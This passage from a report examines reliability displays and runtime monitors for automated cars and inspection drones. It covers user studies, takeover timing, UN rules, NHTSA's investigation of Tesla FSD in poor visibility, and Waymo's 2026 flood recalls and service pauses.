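One objection is that explaining a system makes people trust it more, whether or not they should. Monsaingeon and colleagues provide some support for this. Their 40 drivers used a simulated car with partial automation in three weekly sessions. Half had a basic display. The others also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, with a short text explaining the cause and what to do. Descending notes and vibration in the steering wheel signalled when the automation handed back control.

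Between the first and last sessions, median trust rose by one point on a ten-point scale among drivers with the fuller display and did not rise among those with the basic one. But the fuller display improved lane keeping or distance keeping only in fog, one of the four situations tested. After the automation stopped steering in fog, drivers with the fuller display strayed about 0.30 m from the centre of the lane on average, compared with 0.43 m for those with the basic one. The automation was equally capable in both groups, so the extra trust did not reflect a better system. It could still have been justified if drivers with the fuller display had trusted the automation too little before, but the experiment didn't test that.

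The fuller display taught drivers more about the system's limits in bends and traffic jams, but didn't improve their driving there. In fog, it improved their driving without teaching them more about the system's limits. The text in fog was on screen for only about three seconds. Drivers may have noticed the growing cloud in their peripheral vision, as Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest, or the sounds and vibration may have helped. The experiment tested all of these together, so it can't show which one improved their driving.

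Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when explanations are wrong. The robot gave half the drivers only accurate information, but one in three pieces of information it gave the rest was false. When the robot gave its reasons automatically, both groups obeyed about equally often when it asked them to take over. When drivers had to ask for the reasons, those with the inaccurate robot obeyed less often. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept people from adjusting their trust to a poor system.

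That is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Drivers always had the full explanations on their first drive, so by the time the reasons were optional, those with the inaccurate robot had had longer to notice its mistakes. Drivers also ignored only nine of the roughly 240 requests in the experiment. A request to take over in fog may be right even if part of the explanation is wrong, so ignoring it doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

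Luo and colleagues tested a display on the outside of the car. In virtual reality, 26 pedestrians crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car. In some crossings the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and in others it signaled high or low confidence by how unevenly it braked. The pedestrians felt safer and trusted the car more when it showed a number and when its confidence was high.

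Four participants thought the number was the battery level. Even those who understood that it was the car's confidence in detecting someone may have mistaken it for the probability that the car would stop. A cautious car stops even when it is only 20% sure that someone is there. In the experiment the car always stopped, so the results don't show whether the number helped people decide when to cross. The experiment also didn't test smooth braking without the number, so the comparison was with an odd style of braking.

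Confidence displays don't always raise trust. In two online studies of delivery robots (Cumbal and colleagues, 2025, cited by Luo and colleagues), showing the robots' confidence made them seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

In the façade test by Xu and colleagues, participants' confidence improved more clearly than their performance. They used a normal tablet, a headset that showed everything at once, and a headset that hid safety information until the software detected a problem.

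| Measure | Tablet | Headset, everything shown | Headset, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects marked | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| Own performance, rated 1–7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Ease of finding safety information, 1–7 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

People thought they had done better with the adaptive headset than with the tablet, although they marked fewer defects with it. The difference was a little more than one defect per façade and was not statistically significant. Still, an operator's opinion of a display is poor evidence that it improves inspection. Hiding information also made some people uneasy. One professional pilot pointed out that the user has to trust the software to notice problems.

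### Eyes and attention

A second objection is that a display takes attention away from the road or the drone. In the test by Monsaingeon and colleagues, drivers approaching erased lane markings spent 13% of their looking time on the instrument panel with the fuller display and 5% with the basic one. They also rated their workload higher with the fuller display, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display also raised workload and interfered with participants' search task.

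Helldin and colleagues' seven bars, by contrast, left people freer to do other things. The designs may explain part of the difference, because the bars moved only when the level changed, while the heartbeat moved all the time. Kunze and colleagues' screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase.

The display can help a driver supervising partial automation by prompting them to look up. But a driver who reads three lines of text in fog at 25 m/s travels 25 m for every second of reading, so a car's display should need no more than a glance. A drone operator on the ground can read a little more text if the drone is hovering safely.

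### When the monitor is wrong

A display also passes on the monitor's mistakes. The cost example, in which 100 of 1,000 tasks are in fog, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a user checks every task for which the display shows low reliability, and no others. Both imperfect monitors below also raise false alarms in 5% of the clear tasks.

| What the user goes by | Foggy tasks checked | Clear tasks checked | Total cost |
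|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect display | 100 | 0 | 9.5L |
| Display whose monitor catches 90% of fog | 90 | 45 | 13.0L |
| Own eyes, noticing half of the fog | 50 | 0 | 17.0L |
| Display whose monitor catches 40% of fog | 40 | 45 | 20.5L |
| Nothing (always relies) | 0 | 0 | 24.5L |

An imperfect monitor can still be useful, but the one that detects 40% of the fog makes things worse for a person who would have noticed half of it unaided and now watches the display instead. Makers should therefore compare using the display with what people notice on their own in the same weather, as well as with always relying on the system.

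There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a bad monitor. Conlon and colleagues gave some participants random forecasts to imitate one, but left those results out of their statistical comparison of failures. Fröhlich and colleagues list other studies in which reliability information did not help. In one, people filling in forms on a phone made more errors with reliability indicators than without them.

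### A display for a drone operator

For example, an operator might stand beside a steel bridge while a drone photographs it and software checks the photos for cracks. The bridge's owner wants to find cracks at least 50 mm long.

The display should help the operator decide, after each section of the bridge, whether to move on, photograph the section again or stop for the day.

The probability of detection is more useful to show users than the software's confidence score, because the software gives no score for a crack it misses. The curve that Kompanets and colleagues fitted gives this probability for a 50 mm crack at any image resolution. The drone can estimate the resolution of each photograph from its distance, drift and exposure time. This treats blur as lower resolution, which, as in the earlier survey at dusk, is a rough assumption that the team would have to check.

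The designer then sets the levels. Suppose the owner accepts a probability of detection of 70% or more and wants to reject anything below 55%. With the drone drifting at 0.25 m/s as the light fades, the display would change as follows:

| Exposure | Effective resolution | Probability of detection | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 s | 3 pixels/mm | 76% | Green: "Misses about 1 crack in 4" |
| 1/500 s | 2 pixels/mm | 68% | Amber: "Misses about 1 crack in 3. Low light is blurring images. Hold the drone steadier." |
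| 1/250 s | 1 pixel/mm | 50% | Red: "Misses about half of cracks. Add light or stop." |

The level is worded as a count of misses because the operator never sees them. This wording also keeps the operator from taking green to mean that the bridge is sound. The level improves only after ten photographs in a row meet the higher standard, so that it doesn't flicker.

The message goes beside the camera view, away from flight warnings such as low battery. It doesn't show the wind itself, because the inspection depends on how much the wind blurs the pictures or forces the drone away from the steel. When Xu and colleagues tried animated wind arrows, the professional pilots found them unclear and of little use.

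A map of the bridge records the reliability level of every photograph. Xu and colleagues' headset marked the areas of the façade that the drone had photographed. This map fills in an area only if its photographs were green, and hatches it if they were amber or red. An inspector who reads the results in an office the following week can see which "no crack" results came from photographs taken at dusk.

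The display also needs a forecast. Light fades predictably before sunset, so the software can compare the time left at green with the time the route needs and show a message such as "Good light for 25 minutes. Route needs 40." The operator can then photograph the most heavily loaded joints first.

If the operator tries to leave a section with red photographs, a prompt appears with a short tone: "18 images here are too blurred to rule out cracks. Retake them?" The operator can retake them or mark the places as not inspected. Each section has only one prompt, since a prompt for every photograph would soon become a nuisance. The prompt puts the choice in a sentence because that worked best in the pothole experiment, and it appears while the operator can still change their mind.

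Finally, the display has to show when the drone's reliability is unknown, because keeping the last green reading on screen would be worse than having no display. The curve doesn't account for wet steel, shadow or a drop on the lens. Until the team has measured those conditions, the display turns grey and shows "Reliability unknown" when the drone detects one of them.

### Testing whether it works

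The test should have professional drone operators survey two similar structures with cracks whose positions the researchers know. Each operator should survey one structure with the display and the other with only the camera view and the software's results, in random order.

The researchers should vary how the weather looks separately from image quality. Some sections would be bright but blurred, for example by gusts, and others gloomy but sharp. If operators retake the gloomy sections and accept the bright ones, they are responding to the weather rather than the display.

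The main measure is the share of poor sections that an operator retakes minus the share of good ones. If the display raises both shares equally, it has only made people more cautious. If the improvement in this gap varies between operators with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the researchers need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/20)² ≈ 18 operators for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 20 points. They should also count the cracks still unfound at the end of each survey, record how long the survey took, and ask operators how many of 100 cracks they think the software would find in each section.

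In a few sections, the display should wrongly show green over blurred images. Operators will probably miss more cracks there than they would without the display. The researchers can weight these extra misses by how often the monitor makes this mistake in real flights, then compare them with the extra cracks the display helps operators find elsewhere. If operators miss more cracks overall with the display, the team should improve the monitor before giving the display to anyone.

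## Warning in time, and the Tesla investigation

A drone operator whose display turns red can let the drone hover while deciding what to do. A driver may have only a few seconds after low sun blinds the car's cameras, so a warning can be correct and still come too late. Whether it comes in time depends on a series of delays in both the car and the driver.

### Where the seconds go

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in thickening fog, with a queue of stopped traffic somewhere ahead. The fog comes into view, the runtime monitor recognises it, the car sounds an alert, and the driver takes over and brakes at 6 m/s². With invented but plausible delays, the car covers 300 m before it stops:

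| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fog appears, monitor recognises it | 2 s | 60 m |
| Monitor recognises fog, alert sounds | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert sounds, driver takes control | 5 s | 150 m |
| Driver brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 12.5 s | 300 m |

The car travels 150 m during the takeover, twice the distance it needs for braking. Even a monitor with no delay would save only 75 m, so the alert would still have to sound 225 m before the queue. If visibility is 200 m, neither the camera nor the driver can see the queue from there. The warning therefore has to be about the fog itself and come before anyone knows of a particular hazard in it.

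The car can gain time by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert, it covers 125 m in the 5 seconds and slows to 20 m/s. The driver then needs only 33 m to stop. This cuts the total distance after the alert from 225 m to 158 m, which is more than the driver could cut by reacting two seconds sooner.

How long the system keeps steering after the alert also matters. If it stops after 3 seconds and the driver needs 5 to take over, nobody steers for 60 m. In a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that went straight for that distance would end up 1.8 m to the side of its path, enough to leave its lane. The system should therefore keep steering as well as it can until the driver has control.

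### How long drivers take

Takeover time varies widely between experiments. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

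Drivers can be slow to resume control when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when no hazard was near. The median response time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the system and 6 seconds for those who had been reading a newspaper. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car would travel more than 750 m in that time.

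A maker that designed its warning around the 2.7-second mean would leave many drivers too little time. Even if 95% of drivers respond within 5 seconds, a 5-second warning will be too short in 50 of every 1,000 cases. Makers should base the lead time on the response times of slower drivers, and decide what the car will do if the driver never responds.

Takeover times also tend to make drivers seem readier than they are, because researchers usually measure only until the driver first moves the wheel or pedals. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know there is a stopped lorry in the fog.

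A driver supervising partial automation should take over faster than these figures suggest, because they are supposed to be watching the road already. The 5-second takeover in the example applies to a driver who has stopped watching.

### Staged alerts and false alarms

An alert can start mildly and become more forceful if the driver does nothing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN's rules for partial automation, sets out such a sequence for a driver who looks away from the road. The table gives the latest time each step may come at speeds above 10 km/h, and how far a car at 30 m/s has travelled by then.

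| Time since driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a stop | 540 m |

A carmaker may shorten the sequence of warnings, skip steps or start with the strongest warning. It would make sense to do this in bad weather. Looking at the radio for 5 seconds is risky on a clear road, and much riskier when the cameras can't detect a stopped car more than 60 m ahead. If the monitor detects fog, the car could warn the driver after one or two seconds of looking away.

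Warning in stages also lets the car match each signal to what the driver has to do. "Cameras can't see far, watch the road" needs a different signal from "take over now". If the car uses the same chime for both, drivers will learn from the many mild warnings that they don't have to respond right away.

False alarms have a similar effect. In a 1995 laboratory experiment on alarms of varying reliability, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people's response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true. In the earlier comparison of two monitor settings, 27% of the sensitive setting's alarms were true, compared with 59% of the strict setting's. If drivers responded at those rates, they would act on about 48 of the sensitive setting's 180 true alarms and 82 of the strict setting's 140, so the sensitive setting would protect fewer people even though it detects more.

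Drivers would probably respond more often to both than people in a laboratory, because they have more at stake and can often see the fog themselves. A two-stage design reduces the problem anyway. The car could show a silent light at the sensitive setting and sound a chime only at the strict one, cutting the chimes from 670 to 238. In 40 of the degraded minutes, though, the driver would get only the light, which some drivers wouldn't notice.

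### UN rules on handing back control

The UN's rules for partial automation are much more exact about distracted drivers than about fog. When the system detects that the car is nearing the limit of the conditions the system was designed for, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the rules don't specify how many seconds. If the system detects that it has already passed the limit, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way the driver can control, allowing for reaction time.

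The requirement to detect the limit is weaker. The system "shall aim to" detect it, wording that the regulation uses only where circumstances may prevent success. The maker must document any declared limit that its system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The timing rules apply only once the system has recognised the limit, so a car that never recognises the fog cannot break them. The maker's list of undetectable conditions is therefore one of the most important parts of the approval. The rule is stricter for a blocked sensor, which counts as a failure that the system must be able to detect.

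The regulation also generally lets makers choose a visual, audible or tactile message, or an appropriate combination. But if the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally, the car must add a sound or vibration to the visual warning.

These rules are still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a UN working party sent another set of amendments to a vote in June 2026. These would let the systems do more while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and would strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative objected that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies. A separate proposal from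 May, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would rewrite the paragraph on detecting the system's limits.

The UN sets a minimum warning time for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may stop watching the road. Under the original version of Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it starts bringing itself to a stop. At 30 m/s, it travels 300 m in that time. It has to keep driving safely until then, so it must issue the request while its sensors can still work well enough for another 10 seconds.

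The global rules for automated driving that the UN approved in June 2026 require the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, a system that depends on a person to take over must verify that this person is ready before transferring control, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. This check is a useful addition to a fixed warning time, because the 10 seconds that are plenty for an alert driver may be useless to one who is asleep.

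In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of getting approval before sale. The regulator can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. Its largest inquiry into warnings in bad visibility concerns Tesla.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's partial automation, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added what the regulator calls a degradation detection system. This runtime monitor is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

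NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and concerned how well FSD detects and responds to poor visibility.

On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured, and the number of vehicles under investigation had risen to about 3.2 million. The suspected defect had also become more specific. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes it as the monitor's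 failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

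One would expect that combination if the monitor depends on the same cameras as the detector and fails when the detector does. This is an inference, because the public documents don't describe how the monitor works.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla did not identify a possible effect on the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

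The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles does not give a crash rate per mile driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. In March, the agency was analysing six more recent incidents. Separately, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) explains that the agency opened an audit in 2025 after finding many crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the event.

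The investigation also leaves out much of the bad weather that reduces a camera's performance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. Night was the worst condition in the benchmark tests by Mahin and colleagues, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road could still pass every test in this investigation.

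For counting crashes, however, the definition is sensibly broad. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if the system disengages one second before impact or the driver takes over at the last moment.

### The regulator's questions as an audit

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests, many of which would be good questions for any maker of a car or drone that has to warn people about its limits. The left column below summarises some of them, and the right column suggests what a useful answer would contain.

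| What NHTSA asked Tesla for | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Time from the obstruction coming into view to recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement | Separate times for fog, glare and dust, including the slowest cases |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | A list, with what protects the driver in each |
| Greatest distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Metres, at a stated visibility |
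| The monitor's correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | All four counts for each condition, at the threshold used on the road |
| Training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Numbers for each, and when the maker added them |
| Each alert's appearance, loudness and duration, and whether drivers can suppress it | A recording, and the share of drivers who noticed it |
| Drivers' reaction times, and how the maker recruited the people it tested | Times from ordinary owners, including those who were not expecting an alert |
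| Expected and actual change in crash rate after each update | Crashes per mile in the same conditions, before and after |

The delay between a condition appearing and the monitor recognizing it is the hardest to measure, because something other than the monitor has to establish when the condition began. If a maker counted from the monitor's first reaction, the measured delay would always be zero. It could instead have people mark the moment in recorded video, or drive test cars fitted with a separate visibility sensor.

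A maker may be reluctant to list the conditions its monitor cannot recognise, but an empty list would be less believable than a long one. Drivers also need to know these conditions before a trip, because the monitor will not warn about them. If it cannot recognise dust, for example, the driver has to rely on the manual or notice the dust themselves.

A maker that reports all four counts cannot hide a bad monitor behind a high accuracy percentage. In the example with 200 degraded minutes out of 10,000, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time, but its counts would show no correct alarms and 200 misses. NHTSA asked for these counts for both an older monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe", and a newer one, "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked which changes Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused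 the system to miss more real cases.

For each crash, the agency wants the number and type of visibility alerts on that trip, and the time between the last alert and the impact. It lists three types of alert, one of which is not shown to the driver. Data on that type could reveal whether a car had recorded that its cameras were degraded without warning the driver, which would be a different failure from not detecting the problem.

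### From red with a chime to yellow without one

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to respond.

There could be a reasonable explanation. If the old alert often went off when the car was driving well, drivers may have learned to ignore it, and a red warning with a chime would have become less effective in real emergencies. Yellow commonly means "be careful", and a driver who only needs to watch the road more closely does not need an alarm.

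But a driver may miss a silent alert on a screen, because an attentive driver is watching the road and an inattentive one may be looking at a phone. The finding from the 129 studies that people respond more slowly to visual signals alone is another reason to keep the sound. A mild tone would have been an obvious compromise, with the red alert and chime kept for when the driver has to take over.

Tesla could have tested this directly by giving some drivers the old alert and others the new one, with the same glare and the same number of false alarms over several weeks. The test would need to measure how long drivers took to look up, how many never noticed the alert, and whether those with the chime had begun to ignore it by the end. If Tesla has such a study, it should be able to settle the question quickly.

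### "All conditions"

Drivers also weigh a warning against what they believed about the system before they set off. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When someone posted a video with the comment that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso while FSD was driving.

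These statements may be true in a narrow sense, since a car can keep driving in a whiteout, but a car that had failed to detect the whiteout would also keep driving. Drivers need to know how often the car would miss a stopped vehicle in those conditions.

New owners have no experience of their car in fog, so a maker's statement can strongly affect what they believe about it. Suppose an owner thinks the car is either 99.5% or 80% reliable in fog. A failure is 40 times as likely if the lower figure is right. An owner who at first thought both equally likely would be 98% sure of the lower figure after one failure. An owner whom advertising had made 95% sure of the higher figure would be only 68% sure of the lower one after the same failure, and might well keep driving as before.

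Tesla's official instructions are much stricter than these posts. A footnote on its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. In an email to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, asked how the company reconciled the manuals with its public statements. Topka was also concerned that a planned function would promote FSD to drowsy drivers and encourage people to rely on it too much.

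NHTSA wrote in July that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars had met conditions FSD could not handle, or that they themselves had to intervene. A better alert would help with the first problem, but an alert a second before impact leaves too little time to explain the driver's role. The UN's regulation on driver assistance forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's limits or level of automation, including in website materials. US approval rules set no equivalent condition for Tesla to meet before selling FSD.

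### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla's public defence is that drivers remain responsible and that the technology has improved. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed image. That could recover detail in bright areas that ordinary processing discards, but not where the sensor had already reached its maximum, and it would do little about dust or dense fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla which versions of the car have the feature, and has requested the test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

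The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* predicts that the document contains evidence in favor of radar, but this is a guess from the document's title. Musk maintains that radar made the cars less safe.

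Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. On August 6, NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the requests about the design of the alerts, false braking and the details of each crash. The extension did not cover the requests about the intervals, the monitor's error counts or the change from red to yellow.

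The public may not see the answers. Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response in 2025, so there is no public version of it (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). Some secrecy about software is reasonable, but drivers could use the warning times and the list of unrecognised conditions without learning how the monitor works.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October 2026. NHTSA has stated concerns about the monitor but has not determined that the cars have a defect. It can still close the case without action or seek a recall.

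## Deciding when a driverless fleet should stop for the weather

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so the company that runs the fleet has to decide, for hundreds of cars at once, whether they should be out in the weather. Passengers mainly need to know whether a car will come and whether it will complete the trip.

In 2026, Waymo repeatedly had to decide when to stop its driverless fleet, mostly because of floods. Floods are difficult because the sensors may be working well even when the road is impassable.

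### Choices short of a full stop

Pausing a whole city is the last of several options, and each depends on different information.

| Measure | Information it needs | Main cost | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive more slowly | Visibility and grip, measured by the car | Longer trips | Deep water |
| Avoid certain streets | A map of places that flood, and current rainfall | Detours, and some riders left without a pickup | Floods in places missing from the map |
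| Keep off highways | Conditions along the whole route | Much longer trips | Flooded city streets |
| Pause the city | A forecast hours ahead, or reports from the cars | Every ride | Cars and riders already on the road |

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how a car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also collects weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in that city. Slowing down helps in fog but helps much less on a flooded road, where the car has to stop or take another route.

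Pausing the fleet means losing rides, but running it may leave cars and passengers stuck. Suppose a six-hour pause would cancel 6,000 rides, and running normally through a flood would strand ten cars. If the chance of a flood is 20%, running normally would strand two cars on average, so pausing is worthwhile if stranding one car is worse than losing 3,000 rides. If the chance is 80%, the average rises to eight cars, and pausing is worthwhile if stranding one car is worse than losing 750 rides.

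A fleet takes time to clear the streets, so a company that waits for a more certain flood forecast may act too late. If trips last up to 40 minutes and a car then needs 20 minutes to reach a safe parking place, the company has to stop accepting rides an hour before the flood.

### San Antonio and the recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports, but nobody was hurt.

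Here the car detected the problem but responded badly, whereas the suspected defect in the Tesla investigation is that a monitor failed to detect a problem. The recall report defines the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when a lane may be impassable. The report doesn't give a cause, but one possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it.

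Speed also makes the judgement harder. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and wet-road braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 80 m to stop from 40 mph but 38 m from 25 mph. At 40 mph, it therefore has to judge the water's depth from about twice as far away, and its cameras and lidar can't show that depth.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA lists an estimated 100% of them as having the defect. A fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it, so one car's mistake at a flooded road is stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one human driver's mistake is about other drivers.

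The interim remedy kept cars away from floods but did not change how they responded to flooding. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its cars could drive. It owns the cars, so it could apply these limits to all of them at once. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, says the final remedy was still being developed and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

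The recall report doesn't state how much rain triggers the new limits or which roads they cover, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the limits are. In San Antonio, Waymo resumed autonomous driving before customer rides, according to Transport Topics (2026). That order is sensible because Waymo can find remaining problems using empty cars, without stranding anyone.

### Atlanta floods before the warning

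The interim limits had been in force for a month when heavy rain hit Atlanta on May 20. Quartz (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, spent two and a half hours in a Waymo that day on what should have been a 20-minute trip, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and got out by itself. It then got stuck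 under a bridge, and an agent had to reverse it out again.

Official alerts came too late to help, although Waymo says they are only one of its inputs. Its own cars could have been another input, since a car that gets stuck is good evidence of a flood. The recall called for a map of flood-prone fast roads, which would not normally include a church car park.

On-board detection also seems to have failed in a new way. The San Antonio car slowed for the water, but Knudsen's car entered the second flood at normal speed, so it may not have detected the water. Under the bridge, she saw other cars passing more easily in the left lane while hers took the deeper right lane. Waymo says its software draws inferences from other road users, and how easily they get through water is one of the few clues to its depth.

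The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, but Waymo didn't answer. No forecast would predict such a flood, so the car would have to rely on its own sensors.

### Six cities in May

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the flooding. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston because storms were forecast, and by May 22 it had stopped all service in Texas, according to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. AccuWeather lists six cities where Waymo paused service: Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Service resumed in some of them within days.

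Waymo departed from its earlier pattern in Dallas and Houston by pausing service before any reported trouble there. But a citywide forecast can show that heavy rain is likely, not which underpass will flood, so pausing service across the city also loses rides on dry streets. Waymo told AccuWeather that it was also refining its operations in heavy rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. If that works, it should need fewer citywide pauses.

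Waymo stopped freeway trips in the same week, but Roy and Gomes (2026) report that it did so because it was working on how its cars handle construction zones. California's freeway ban in November wasn't about weather either. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that followed the ban, and neither concerns weather. These restrictions shouldn't count as evidence of how well the cars cope with rain.

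### San Francisco: one late pause and one early one

Waymo had already paused San Francisco for weather on December 25, 2025, after a flash flood warning. On November 18, 2026, it waited longer.

A storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on downtown San Francisco, nearly the average for all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it paused service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five of its cars got stuck in flooded streets.

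Unlike in Atlanta, the company knew the storm was coming, so its mistake was probably accepting too much risk. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that around 10:20 a.m. a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over more than ten times. If the car was pulling over because it had detected water, the company had strong evidence of flooding from its own fleet well before the pause.

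An operator could turn that signal into a rule, such as pausing new rides when three cars in different neighbourhoods meet impassable water within ten minutes. Requiring different neighbourhoods would prevent one burst pipe from pausing rides across the city. The rule would have to count cars that turn back as well as those that get stuck, because a pause triggered only by stuck cars would come too late to help the passengers in them.

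At about the same time, a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking what a bystander described as the shallowest of the flooded lanes. A car in San Antonio had entered water it should have avoided, while this one apparently stopped for water that other drivers could cross. A stricter rule about water makes cars less likely to enter deep water but more likely to stop for shallow water, unless they also get better at judging depth.

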